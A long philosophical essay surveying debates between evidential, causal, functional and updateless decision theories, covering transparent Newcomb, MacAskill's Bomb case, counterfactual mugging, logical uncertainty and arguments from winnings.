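EDT, as its defenders usually state it, tells an agent to use everything she knows, so its standard verdict is to take both boxes. The agent in Di Lavore and Román's model chooses an act, as an ordinary evidential theorist does, but she evaluates it as if she had not yet seen what is in the boxes. The idea of choosing by evidence neither requires nor forbids this. The two papers can agree about how conditioning works and still disagree about whether to evaluate the act from before or after she looks.

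### When people learn the other side's move

Many people also choose differently once their uncertainty is gone. In *Thinking Through Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had eighty Princeton undergraduates play prisoner's dilemmas for money on a computer, against a different opponent each time. The students usually had to choose without knowing their opponent's move, but in some rounds the computer first told them what the opponent had done. They faced the same dilemmas when the opponent's move was unknown, when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and when they knew the opponent had defected.

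| What the player knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The opponent had defected | 3% |
| The opponent had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing about the opponent's move | 37% |

Many students defected when they knew their opponent had defected and when they knew she had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know her move. They seem to have had no reason to cooperate, since they would have defected whatever they learned. EDT offers one explanation, which is that a student's own cooperation is some evidence that a similar person has cooperated too, but only while she doesn't know the other's move. Shafir and Tversky thought instead that people act as if they could influence the other player, without believing that they can, and called this "quasi-magical" thinking.

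The opponents in this experiment had not predicted anything, so an updateless player would have had no special reason to reward known cooperators. The low rate of cooperation with them therefore may not mean that most people would take both transparent boxes.

### Which facts hold in every imagined case?

A perfect predictor raises a new difficulty, even under Drescher's rule. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong points out that an agent who sees the million must be about to take only the large box, because otherwise the predictor would have left it empty. Only one choice is consistent with what she knows, so Leong thinks it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what she should do.

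Leong solves this by *erasing* some information, so that more than one consistent possibility remains. If we forget that the large box is full, the agent either sees a full box and takes only that, or sees an empty box and takes both. We also have to widen the comparison class from agents who see a million to all agents who reach the end of the problem. Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000.

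The predictor still has to work out what a two-boxer would do in front of a full box, but if the predictor is perfect, no two-boxer can be in front of one. Leong answers that the predictor can give the agent's decision process an *input* that represents a full box, since an input can represent an impossible situation.

Erasing too much information about the agent also causes problems. Suppose she will next choose between $1,000 and $2,000 if she takes one box, and between nothing and $10 million if she takes both. If we erase everything about how she makes decisions, we can't say what either first choice is worth, because we no longer know that she would then pick the larger sum. Leong suggests combining the three decisions into one policy and evaluating that.

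Leong later came to think that a problem's wording often shows which facts we may change. "The small box *always* contains $1,000" applies to every case we might imagine, while "the small box contains $1,000" could apply to every case or only the actual one. If a problem states that the large box holds either nothing or a million, and in this case a million, the first part applies to every case and the second only to the actual one. Readers also tend to apply anything in the "rules of the game" to every case. The predictor's accuracy can be ambiguous in the same way. "She is a perfect predictor" suggests that she would have been right whatever the agent chose. But if the agent merely learns from a reliable source that *this* prediction will turn out correct, we may not be able to infer anything about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

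This suggests the objection that a well-posed problem doesn't need erasure. We can write the agent as a short computer program that receives "full" or "empty" and returns "one" or "both". The predictor is a second program, which runs the first on the input "full" and fills the box if the answer is "one". An agent program that returns "both" on the input "full" gets an empty box, and no contradiction arises. We can then compare agent programs by how much they win.

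Leong answers that whoever writes the programs has already interpreted the story. The story describes an agent who sees a full box. In the programs, seeing a full box is one of two inputs that she might receive, or that the predictor might use to test her. Leong now prefers to say that we *relax* an assumption, from "she sees a full box" to "she sees one, or the predictor considers what she would do if she saw one". Leong thinks social convention, not mathematics, determines which assumption to relax.

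Leong seems right that someone has to make this choice, and the critic seems right that nothing is left to erase once she has made it. But neither point explains why people disagree about the transparent boxes. If we lower the predictor's accuracy from 100% to 99%, an agent can see the million and take both boxes without inconsistency, yet CDT and FDT still recommend opposite choices. A causal theorist can accept that the general rules allowed for an empty box, but she will add that the actual box is full and that she is choosing in the actual case.

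### A bomb in plain view

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a higher-stakes case of choosing with full information. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put a bomb in Left if and only if it predicted that she would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left her a note explaining that it predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

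Under CDT and EDT, she should pay the $100 and take Right. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take Left despite the bomb, because if her algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, and the box would have been empty. Before she looks, a policy of taking Left even if she sees a bomb has a one in a trillion trillion chance of killing her and otherwise costs nothing, while taking Right whenever she sees a bomb costs her $100 almost every time. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless she values her life at more than about $100 trillion trillion.

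MacAskill thinks this breaks a principle that any decision theory should respect, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and what each option will bring her should take the option with the highest utility. She doesn't need a theory of expected value, since nothing is uncertain. MacAskill adds that a similar principle could cover agents who are nearly certain.

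Guaranteed Payoffs is plausible, but it isn't neutral between the two sides, because anyone who accepts it has already rejected updateless advice in Bomb and in two other cases. It implies that the hitchhiker should keep her money once she is in town, as several readers replied under the critique, and that an agent who sees the million should take both boxes. Rejecting the updateless advice is more attractive in Bomb because following it means a horrible death rather than the loss of $1,000.

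MacAskill's description also leaves open what the predictor predicted. In a comment under the critique, Wei Dai asked what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb in Left, it will take Left, so the predictor will almost always leave Left empty. If the agent sees a bomb there, the predictor has made its rare mistake, and updateless decision theory tells her to take Right. She can follow the policy "Left if it is empty, Right if there is a bomb", which almost always saves her $100 and never kills her, so on this reading MacAskill's objection does not arise.

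The case works against FDT only if the simulated agent sees a bomb, so that the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to one. This applies Drescher's repair to a different pair of boxes. The conflict is then real, and FDT's defenders have to explain why anyone should take Left.

### How did she come to be there?

Demski's defence starts from the rule that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it. He calls this the problem's "construction" and thinks we should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the predictor's error rate. Agents who would take Left almost never see a bomb, and they save $100. Demski thinks that criticising them for the rare case where they do see one is like criticising a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost.

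Demski also notes that the two sides may not mean the same thing by a decision problem. Suppose an author left out the predictor and described only two boxes, one with a bomb and one that costs $100. This would still be the same problem under CDT and EDT, because the facts relevant to those theories are unchanged. Under FDT it would be a completely different problem, and an agent following FDT would pay the $100.

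MacAskill objected that an agent who judged everything by her earlier beliefs would ignore what she learns. Suppose she expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. Surely she should not order avocado because it looked better beforehand. Demski replies that she would order hummus, because the best policy by her earlier beliefs is to order whichever she turns out to like. In ordinary cases like this one, choosing a policy in advance gives the same result as updating. The results can differ when, as in Bomb, someone has acted on a forecast of how she would respond to the information.

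Demski's rule is a sensible demand on authors, and it would have exposed the gap that Dai found. But a critic can fully explain how agents come to face the bomb and still deny that this explanation should guide their choice. MacAskill sees little appeal in judging a decision-maker by how she does in possible worlds other than her own. A person who sees the bomb knows the result of taking each box, and learning how rarely people like her end up there would not change either result. The comparison with the gambler is also imperfect, because he has already placed his bet when he loses, whereas she has not yet taken a box.

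A defender can answer, as in the hitchhiker's case, that the predictor would have foreseen any tendency to back out. But this gives the agent a further reason to take Left only if she already accepts that she should make the choice she would have wanted before she looked.

Dai thought one version of the objection succeeded, at least for humans. If the simulation sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent might reason that if she is the simulation, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. So she should take Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness because it values whole histories of the world, not the fortunes of whichever person in them is "me". In effect, an agent who follows it cares about her copies as much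 as herself.

Another reader replied that even a selfish person would want, before she opened her eyes, to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but pointed out that she could say she had made no such commitment and that, given what she cared about, it was now rational to take Right. Dai was not sure how to answer her without showing that something was wrong with being selfish in this way.

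## Should a choice be judged before or after the coin is known?

In counterfactual mugging, an agent can follow the best policy, lose money, and get nothing back. By contrast, the hitchhiker who pays gets home alive, and the agent who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box gets $1 million.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a meeting with Omega, a superhuman predictor that never lies. Omega tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin and is asking her for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails. She had never heard of the game before.

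| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| She would refuse after tails | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of $0. After the coin lands tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing at that point, because paying would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of anything good. An updateless agent pays, because she compares the two rows of the table by their expected values before the toss.

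Defenders of the hitchhiker's payment could say that people who would refuse to pay hardly ever get the chance to refuse, since the driver leaves them in the desert. They can't say this about counterfactual mugging, because Omega asks refusers for $100 as often as it asks payers, whenever the coin lands tails. A payer would have gained only if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it landed tails.

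### What the story rules out

Suppose Omega had explained the game a day earlier. Nesov suggests that the agent could then sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she ever refused to pay Omega the $100. A causal theorist would sign, since her signature would lead Omega to predict that she will pay. As with the transparent boxes, though, she has to sign before Omega makes its prediction. Signing after the prediction but before the toss only adds an even chance of losing $100, so a causal theorist values it at $50 less than doing nothing. An evidential theorist would still sign at that point, because her signature is evidence that Omega predicted payment.

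Nesov's agent never gets this opportunity, and Nesov removes some other ordinary reasons to pay. The deal is offered only once, so she can't hope to be luckier next time. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* quotes an older version by Josh Korff, in which a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god every day. Another reader remarked that paying is much less surprising when the game is repeated.

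Nesov's coin is also deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a suitably random coin lands heads in some branches of reality and tails in others, so an agent who paid the $100 could think of herself as getting $10,000 for someone very like her in another branch. Nesov's coin lands the same way in practically every branch, so almost nobody gets the $10,000.

Nesov doesn't say how Omega makes its prediction, and one possible method gives even a causal theorist a reason to pay. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent in such detail that the simulation has her experiences, and asks it to pay. As in Dai's version of the bomb case, an agent who hears the request can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she thinks these equally likely and cares about the real person's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950 for her even after she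 hears the request. But Omega might be able to predict her choice without creating anyone who has experiences, and then she would no longer have this reason to pay.

### A commitment she never made

Before the toss, the agent would have planned for both results and would have wanted herself to pay after tails. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* asked what it would be like if the coin landed heads and Omega apologised, saying that it would have given her $10,000 but had foreseen that she would refuse to pay after tails. The agent would surely wish she were the sort of person who pays, and that requires her to pay when the coin does land tails. Parfit would presumably answer, as he did about useful dispositions in general, that it can be rational to become such a person and still irrational to pay.

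Demski defends paying by arguing that we assess decision procedures in advance, by their expected value as we see it now, and one that pays does better by that measure. A causal theorist who asks how she should handle future muggings will also want a procedure that pays. She might reconsider when Omega turns up, but she would then be relying on principles she now thinks are mistaken.

Leong accepts this for future muggings but asks about the one that has already happened. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who acts as though she had committed herself to one box discovers that she was in effect already committed, and she gets a million. After tails, the agent in Nesov's case would rather discover that she was never committed, which she can do by refusing to pay. Demski replied that an agent may refuse a few muggings while she is still learning how to reason, but that refusing forever would clearly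 be a mistake. This reply again uses Demski's rule that a problem needs an account of how agents come to face it. Leong noted that the reply sounds a lot like permission to refuse if she will only ever meet Omega once.

Another reader offered a more everyday case. A lottery company sells $100 tickets for a single prize of $10,000. Only two tickets are left when its van stops at your house, and you are out. Your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Some readers thought you owe him $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will keep seeing Bob, and you may want him to do the same again. Without the friendship, it is much less obvious that you would owe someone for a good bet they placed for you. Bob also did not make a win conditional on your willingness to pay for a loss.

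### Resolute choosers

Economists and philosophers were arguing about plans and later temptations long before anyone wrote about Omega. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) adopted the economist Robert Strotz's distinction between myopic and sophisticated choosers and defended a third type, the resolute chooser. A myopic chooser takes each decision as it comes. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and avoids plans she won't carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, even if she would later prefer to do something else.

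If Omega had announced the game in advance, a sophisticated chooser would have foreseen that she would refuse to pay, and would have been willing to spend up to $4,950 on a contract that prevented her from refusing. A resolute chooser would not have needed the contract, because she would have kept to her plan to pay.

The standard test of resoluteness is the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, McClennen and Gauthier think that someone who did well to form the intention is rationally required to drink. They hold that an act is rational if it follows from the way of deliberating that serves the agent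 best, even if a different act would serve her better. Many philosophers find it absurd that rationality would require drinking the toxin.

Even if McClennen and Gauthier are right about the toxin, their view may not extend to Nesov's agent. The person who drinks the toxin formed a plan and already has a million dollars in the bank, whereas Nesov's agent has made no plan and gained nothing. Gauthier's later view even seems to favour refusing to pay, since after tails the agent's willingness to pay only leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never had it.

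In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) describes a rule that does not require the earlier plan. He arrives at it through a puzzle from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses Eden, which lowers her total by 10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking any one piece does not change whether she takes infinitely many, so she takes every piece and ends up at −9.

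Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't blame decision theory for this, because Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself to stop. Meacham draws a principle from their discussion that he calls the *Binding Principle*: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. A causal theorist could use the principle to excuse her refusal to pay Omega.

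Meacham rejects it. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different problem, and her success there doesn't make the advice to the original Eve any better. He grants that we couldn't blame a theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories do avoid this one, including his own "cohesive" decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It ranks strategies by

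CoEU(S) = Σ<sub>w</sub> ic(w : S) iu(w)

S is a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and w ranges over the possible worlds. ic(w : S) is her *initial* credence in w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is the initial utility she gave to w. If she initially considered the coin fair and didn't favour any opposing predictor, the strategy of paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing, so she pays even though she never planned to.

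One objection is that the agent shouldn't act on credences she no longer has. Meacham thinks this begs the question if it assumes that acting reasonably just means maximising expected utility by one's current credences. He also points out that what she has learned still counts, because the strategy assigns different acts to agents who know different things. This seems a fair reply, but Eve's case supports paying Omega less than it might appear to. Eve ends up worse off in the actual world, whereas someone who refuses Omega loses nothing there, and many people don't find refusing counterintuitive. Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory also has awkward results elsewhere. On this theory, an alcoholic who enjoys the company at a bar should go there even though she expects to drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

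Bermúdez (2010) objects that the perspective from which resolute choice looks compelling isn't the one from which an agent has to act. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, also resists the appeal to resoluteness. His arguments rely on the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent can't reach the heads branch, so on this principle the $10,000 is irrelevant to her choice. An agent who pays must reject the principle, and no further detail about Omega or the coin would settle whether she should.

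### When both sides of the coin pay

Leong and the LessWrong contributor Cousin_it independently devised a variant that challenges this principle, the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin and tells the agent the result. Either way, Omega asks her for $100, then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had she been told the opposite result.

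| Policy | Her total after heads | Her total after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent holds fixed what she would have done after tails, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, so she refuses. She would refuse after tails for the same reason, so she gets nothing either way. An agent who always pays makes $9,900 however the coin lands and, unlike the payer in the original problem, actually receives the money. Leong concluded that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts.

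A commenter objected that a selfish agent has an ordinary reason to pay in this game. She reasons the same way after heads as she would have after tails, so if she pays, Omega has almost certainly predicted that she would have paid after the other result too. Her situation resembles the twin prisoner's dilemma, with a merely possible version of herself as the twin. She can rely on this link without caring how much money that other version would have had. In Nesov's problem, only the version who saw heads benefits, so a selfish agent can consistently refuse to pay there while paying in this game.

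Leong agreed that paying in the new game doesn't commit the agent to paying in the old one, but maintained that it defeats the strongest objection, that we should consider only possibilities consistent with what we know. Leong suggested weakening the link between the two choices by having Omega ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads. A policy of always paying would still make $9,900 or $9,800, but the agent could no longer assume she would make the same choice in both cases.

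The variant shows that an agent can lose real money by ignoring what she would have done in a situation she knows isn't actual. But the argument doesn't use the payoffs in that situation, and the original problem is about whether those payoffs count. I would treat the variant and the original as different problems.

### Which prior?

With Nesov's sums, paying is the better policy if the prior probability of heads is above about 1%, so the agent doesn't need to be sure the coin is fair. She does need to consider who else might be making predictions. Another reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so she should refuse if p is above about 33%.

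One reply was that No-mega hardly matters once Omega is standing in front of her. But this requires her to update on Omega's arrival, and she would then need a reason not to update on tails as well. A better reply was that a being who rewards people for paying Omega is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel out. This is plausible, but it makes her decision depend on guesses about beings she may never meet.

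*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) concerns the source of the 0.5 in the calculation, which is Omega's statement that the coin was fair. Since Nesov's agent hears about the coin and the result together, she may never have given heads a probability of one half. If so, she has to construct the "earlier" point from which she evaluates the choice.

Meacham considers three ways to construct it. The agent could use the first credences she ever had, but he finds this arbitrary. He prefers that she use her "ur-prior", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Or, as Dennis Whitcomb suggested to him, she could use the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. Some philosophers think that there is only one correct ur-prior. If there are several, two agents with the same evidence and desires could meet Omega, and one might be right to pay while the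 other was right to refuse.

### A digit of pi

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks her for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid if it were even. Before she knows the digit, she may well think odd and even equally likely, and then a policy of paying looks worth $4,950, as it did with the coin.

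A coin toss has a natural "before", when the result was still open, but the digit of pi doesn't, because it was always 8. It seemed open only because the agent didn't know it, and how long she stays ignorant depends on how fast she calculates. Someone who has memorised the digits already knew it when Omega arrived, though even she didn't know it as a small child. An ur-prior doesn't help either, because the axioms of arithmetic settle the digit. Any prior that obeys the laws of probability and gives the axioms a probability of 1 must also give "even" a probability of 1. Demski thinks it is sensible to refuse if the bet is on the first digit of pi, but can't call either answer right or wrong if it is on the fifth.

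*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues for judging the choice from the earlier state of ignorance. In its example, an AI that can't yet calculate the millionth digit has to write a successor that can. The successor will face Omega, and its winnings go to the AI. Deciding whether the successor should pay if Omega asks amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers both outcomes equally likely, so it takes the bet and writes a successor that pays even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. To choose this way without instructions from a predecessor, an agent would need a permanent "logical prior" over mathematical statements and would have to keep caring about worlds it can prove impossible. The post calls this conclusion "pretty startling" and asks for a way out.

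It is also unclear what Omega predicts. In Nesov's account, Omega finds the step in the agent's program that works out whether the digit is even, swaps the result, and runs the rest. A commenter asked what Omega would do if the bet were on whether 0 is even. Nesov replied that this change would be harder to make, because much more of the agent's knowledge depends on the answer, but that the principle is the same. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do *if the digit were odd*, but there is one to what she would do *if Omega told her it was odd*, which Omega can find by running her program on that message. Even that answer is clear only if she takes Omega's word for it, because if she checks the digit herself, she will find that the message is false.

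A reader of the 2012 post proposed that Omega predict the agent's choice by comparing the lengths of proofs. If "the digit is even, so she pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so she refuses", Omega should conclude that she would pay. Another reader objected that this penalises an agent if the digit itself has a very short proof. The reply was that a digit that easy to work out may not be a fair substitute for a coin, since the agent would have had no reason to commit herself.

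*Doubts about Updatelessness* argues from these difficulties that the agent's real task is to influence Omega's calculation, and that she needn't care about impossible worlds. Suppose the digit is odd, and two agents both know how to calculate it. In its calculation, Omega alters their reasoning so that the digit comes out even. One agent accepts the altered result and refuses to pay, so she gets nothing. The other calculates the digit by a route that Omega overlooked and still finds that it is odd. She infers that she must be inside Omega's calculation, where paying costs her nothing, so she agrees to pay. The real version of her then collects the reward. The post considers it unfair that Omega rewards such a detail of how she thinks.

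It proposes that an agent should update on everything Omega's supposition leaves unchanged, and choose a policy only for the rest. Suppose Omega offers $2 after heads to anyone who would pay $1 after tails, and the agent can first look at a clue that matches the coin 75% of the time. If she always pays, she averages 50 cents. If Omega asks what she would have done after tails *with the same clue*, she can pay only when the clue points to heads and average 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = 62.5 cents, so she should look at the clue and use it. If Omega supposes the clue would have been different too, she does better to settle her policy before she looks. For the digit of pi, she would have to know which parts of mathematics Omega leaves unchanged when it imagines a different digit, and Nesov's story doesn't specify them.

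## Can counting winnings show which decision theory is right?

One-boxers in Newcomb's problem usually end up much richer than two-boxers, and they have long taunted two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis responded on behalf of two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981).

Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their box was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". A good enough predictor can make irrational people rich if it wants to. Lewis preferred to call such people "pre-rewarded", because the money is in place before they act.

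He hoped that one-boxers could accept this moral too, since a good predictor could surely make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined the predictor announcing instead that he will leave a million only for people he expects to do what EDT counts as irrational. If taking one box is irrational under EDT, then taking one box is nearly conclusive evidence of a million, which makes it rational under EDT. The same contradiction arises if taking both is irrational. If the two options are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. But then taking both pays $1,000 more, so they aren't tied after all.

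Such a predictor is therefore impossible, and an evidential theorist can consistently deny that a rational agent could expect, as she chooses, to do worse than irrational agents. Lewis regretfully called the argument a standoff. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument from wealth leaves the dispute unresolved.

Lewis's proof covers only what an agent expects at the moment of choice. When the boxes are transparent, EDT recommends taking both, but anyone can foresee, before the players look, that those who would take only one will mostly end up richer. So a functional decision theorist can taunt evidential theorists in the same way.

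### Which players should we compare?

Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each group. Their average winnings are:

| Comparison class | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who plays | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Players whose opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Players whose opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

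Two-boxers make $1,000 more than one-boxers in each of the lower rows but $979,000 less overall, because 990 of the one-boxers have a full box and only 10 of the two-boxers do. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Both sides can accept all the figures and still disagree about which row matters.

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that borrows Lewis's title, argues for the lower rows. He thinks that winnings are relevant only if the players face the same choice, and that choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 is not the same choice as choosing between nothing and $1,000. He imagines giving a dinner at which known causal theorists can order from a five-star menu, while known evidential theorists must choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists would eat better, but this would be no evidence for CDT. One-boxers can answer that this host treats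 guests according to their opinions, whereas Newcomb's predictor considers only what people are going to do.

*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues against the claim that two-boxers who end up with little money never had the opportunity to get more. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of her own accord, but a hidden mechanism would have made her do it if she had been about to do otherwise. Some philosophers conclude that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this can't also defend two-boxers by saying they lacked the opportunity to get more.

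It is also hard to say in general what would count as equal opportunities. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow explores this through a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Their predictor is right 90% of the time, so over many games Erica would average $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe considers this unfair and asks how one-boxing would have done in her games, where the box is full only 10% of the time. It would have averaged $100,000, $1,000 less than she makes.

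Erica then reminds Chloe of a game with a black door and a white door. The predictor puts $100 behind whichever door it expects a player not to choose, and it is right 80% of the time. If Chloe always picks black, she averages $20, but white would have averaged $80 in the same games. If she always picks white, black would have averaged $80. Either choice therefore fails her test. She revises the test and eventually decides that the sign of rationality is how much wealth a person creates in the long run, not how much she ends up with. So a causal theorist can connect rationality with riches, but she needs a more complicated measure than the table suggests.

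### A bet that evidential theorists lose

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) dismissed the argument from wealth. As Schwarz describes it, one of Arntzenius's examples turns that argument against EDT. In this example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

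If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet pays $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs $1 and the Yankees bet costs $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox either way. A causal theorist can't affect the game, so she bets on the stronger team. Their long-run averages are:

Yankees: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × (−$2) = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × (−$1) = −$0.70

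In *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, Ahmed and Price (2011) make two objections. The first is that the example is subtly incoherent. They rely here on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. The example is strange, since an agent who hears that she will win can apparently decide which team wins by choosing her bet.

Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. In his later book, as Schwarz reports it, Ahmed counts a result as foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. By then she has heard the prediction. Among people who heard "win", Red Sox bettors make $1 more than Yankees bettors, and among people who heard "lose", Red Sox bettors lose $1 less.

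In Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist divides the players into groups and the evidential theorist prefers the overall average, but in the baseball case they do the reverse. Both are consistent, because an evidential theorist always groups people by what they know, and a causal theorist always groups them by the facts they can't influence. But Schwarz points out that judging people by their expected winnings given what they know is what EDT recommends, so the argument for EDT has EDT as a premise. He admits that he can't justify his own grouping from neutral premises either, and concludes that arguments from wealth always beg the question.

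Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, is also unimpressed by arguments that compare winnings, because for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average than the other. Weatherson's example is a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

### Testing theories like medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks that results can still show which theory is right if we test decision theories as a pharmacologist tests medicines. In these imaginary experiments, we assume that the agent has accurate beliefs about her situation, then work out the average results. As in any experiment, we must choose an independent variable, which is what the experimenter changes.

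If we change only the act, and control for everything it doesn't cause, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If we instead change people's decision theory before the predictor studies them, the forecasts change too, and people whose theory recommends one box earn far more. Greene concludes that the two sides disagree about what to vary, and that the usual argument over how to define expected utility is a distraction. Testing theories instead of acts also avoids EDT's advice not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, since adopting a theory that forbids smoking prevents no lesions and only deprives people of the pleasure of smoking.

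The experiments don't settle which variable to choose, so Greene needs a separate argument for testing theories. Ignorance, weakness and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, but it would be odd if rationality did too. Once we remove the other differences between people, the most successful should be the most rational. Greene also corrects a common version of Lewis's reply. The predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, not irrationality as such. A causal theorist who thinks one-boxing is irrational should admit that rational people end up poorer here. She can still remain a causal theorist, since she never accepted that rationality must lead to success.

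Greene's test supports one-boxing in fewer cases than FDT does. The experiment has to start when the agent could adopt a theory, and no theory she adopts can affect a forecast made before she was born. Comparing people by forecasts made before their birth would test whatever produces agents, not the agents' own rationality. FDT recommends one-boxing however old the forecast is, if it is based on a good enough model of her.

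The date of the forecast also causes trouble for Meacham's cohesive decision theory, if we read the theory causally. An agent who sets aside all her evidence doesn't know whether the forecast has already been made. With a nearly perfect predictor, she should favour one-boxing only if she thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the forecast is still to come, and it is unclear where she would get that probability.

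### What makes a problem fair?

Greene excludes experiments in which the rewards depend on the agent's decision theory. A demon who kills causal theorists doesn't discredit CDT, just as poisoning patients who receive a flu treatment doesn't make the treatment less effective.

Yudkowsky and Soares set a similar limit. They accept that no theory can win everywhere, because a mind reader might pay a million dollars to people who follow EDT, or to people who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet and would do very well if a predictor rewarded its followers. They claim only that FDT appears to do best in *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor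 doesn't care how or why someone takes one box, and they say they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

A footnote in their paper shows that this is hard to make precise. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the game seems unfair to Fiona. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with a causal theorist's result in a game that uses a copy of him instead, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

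Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected it, he published his comments as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), where he doubts that there is a neutral definition of a fair problem. He asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If an act only has to be evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT, as in the smoking lesion, where abstainers are healthier on average. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the result also depends on what is in the box, which the player doesn't control. Schwarz sees a reading of "depend" on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

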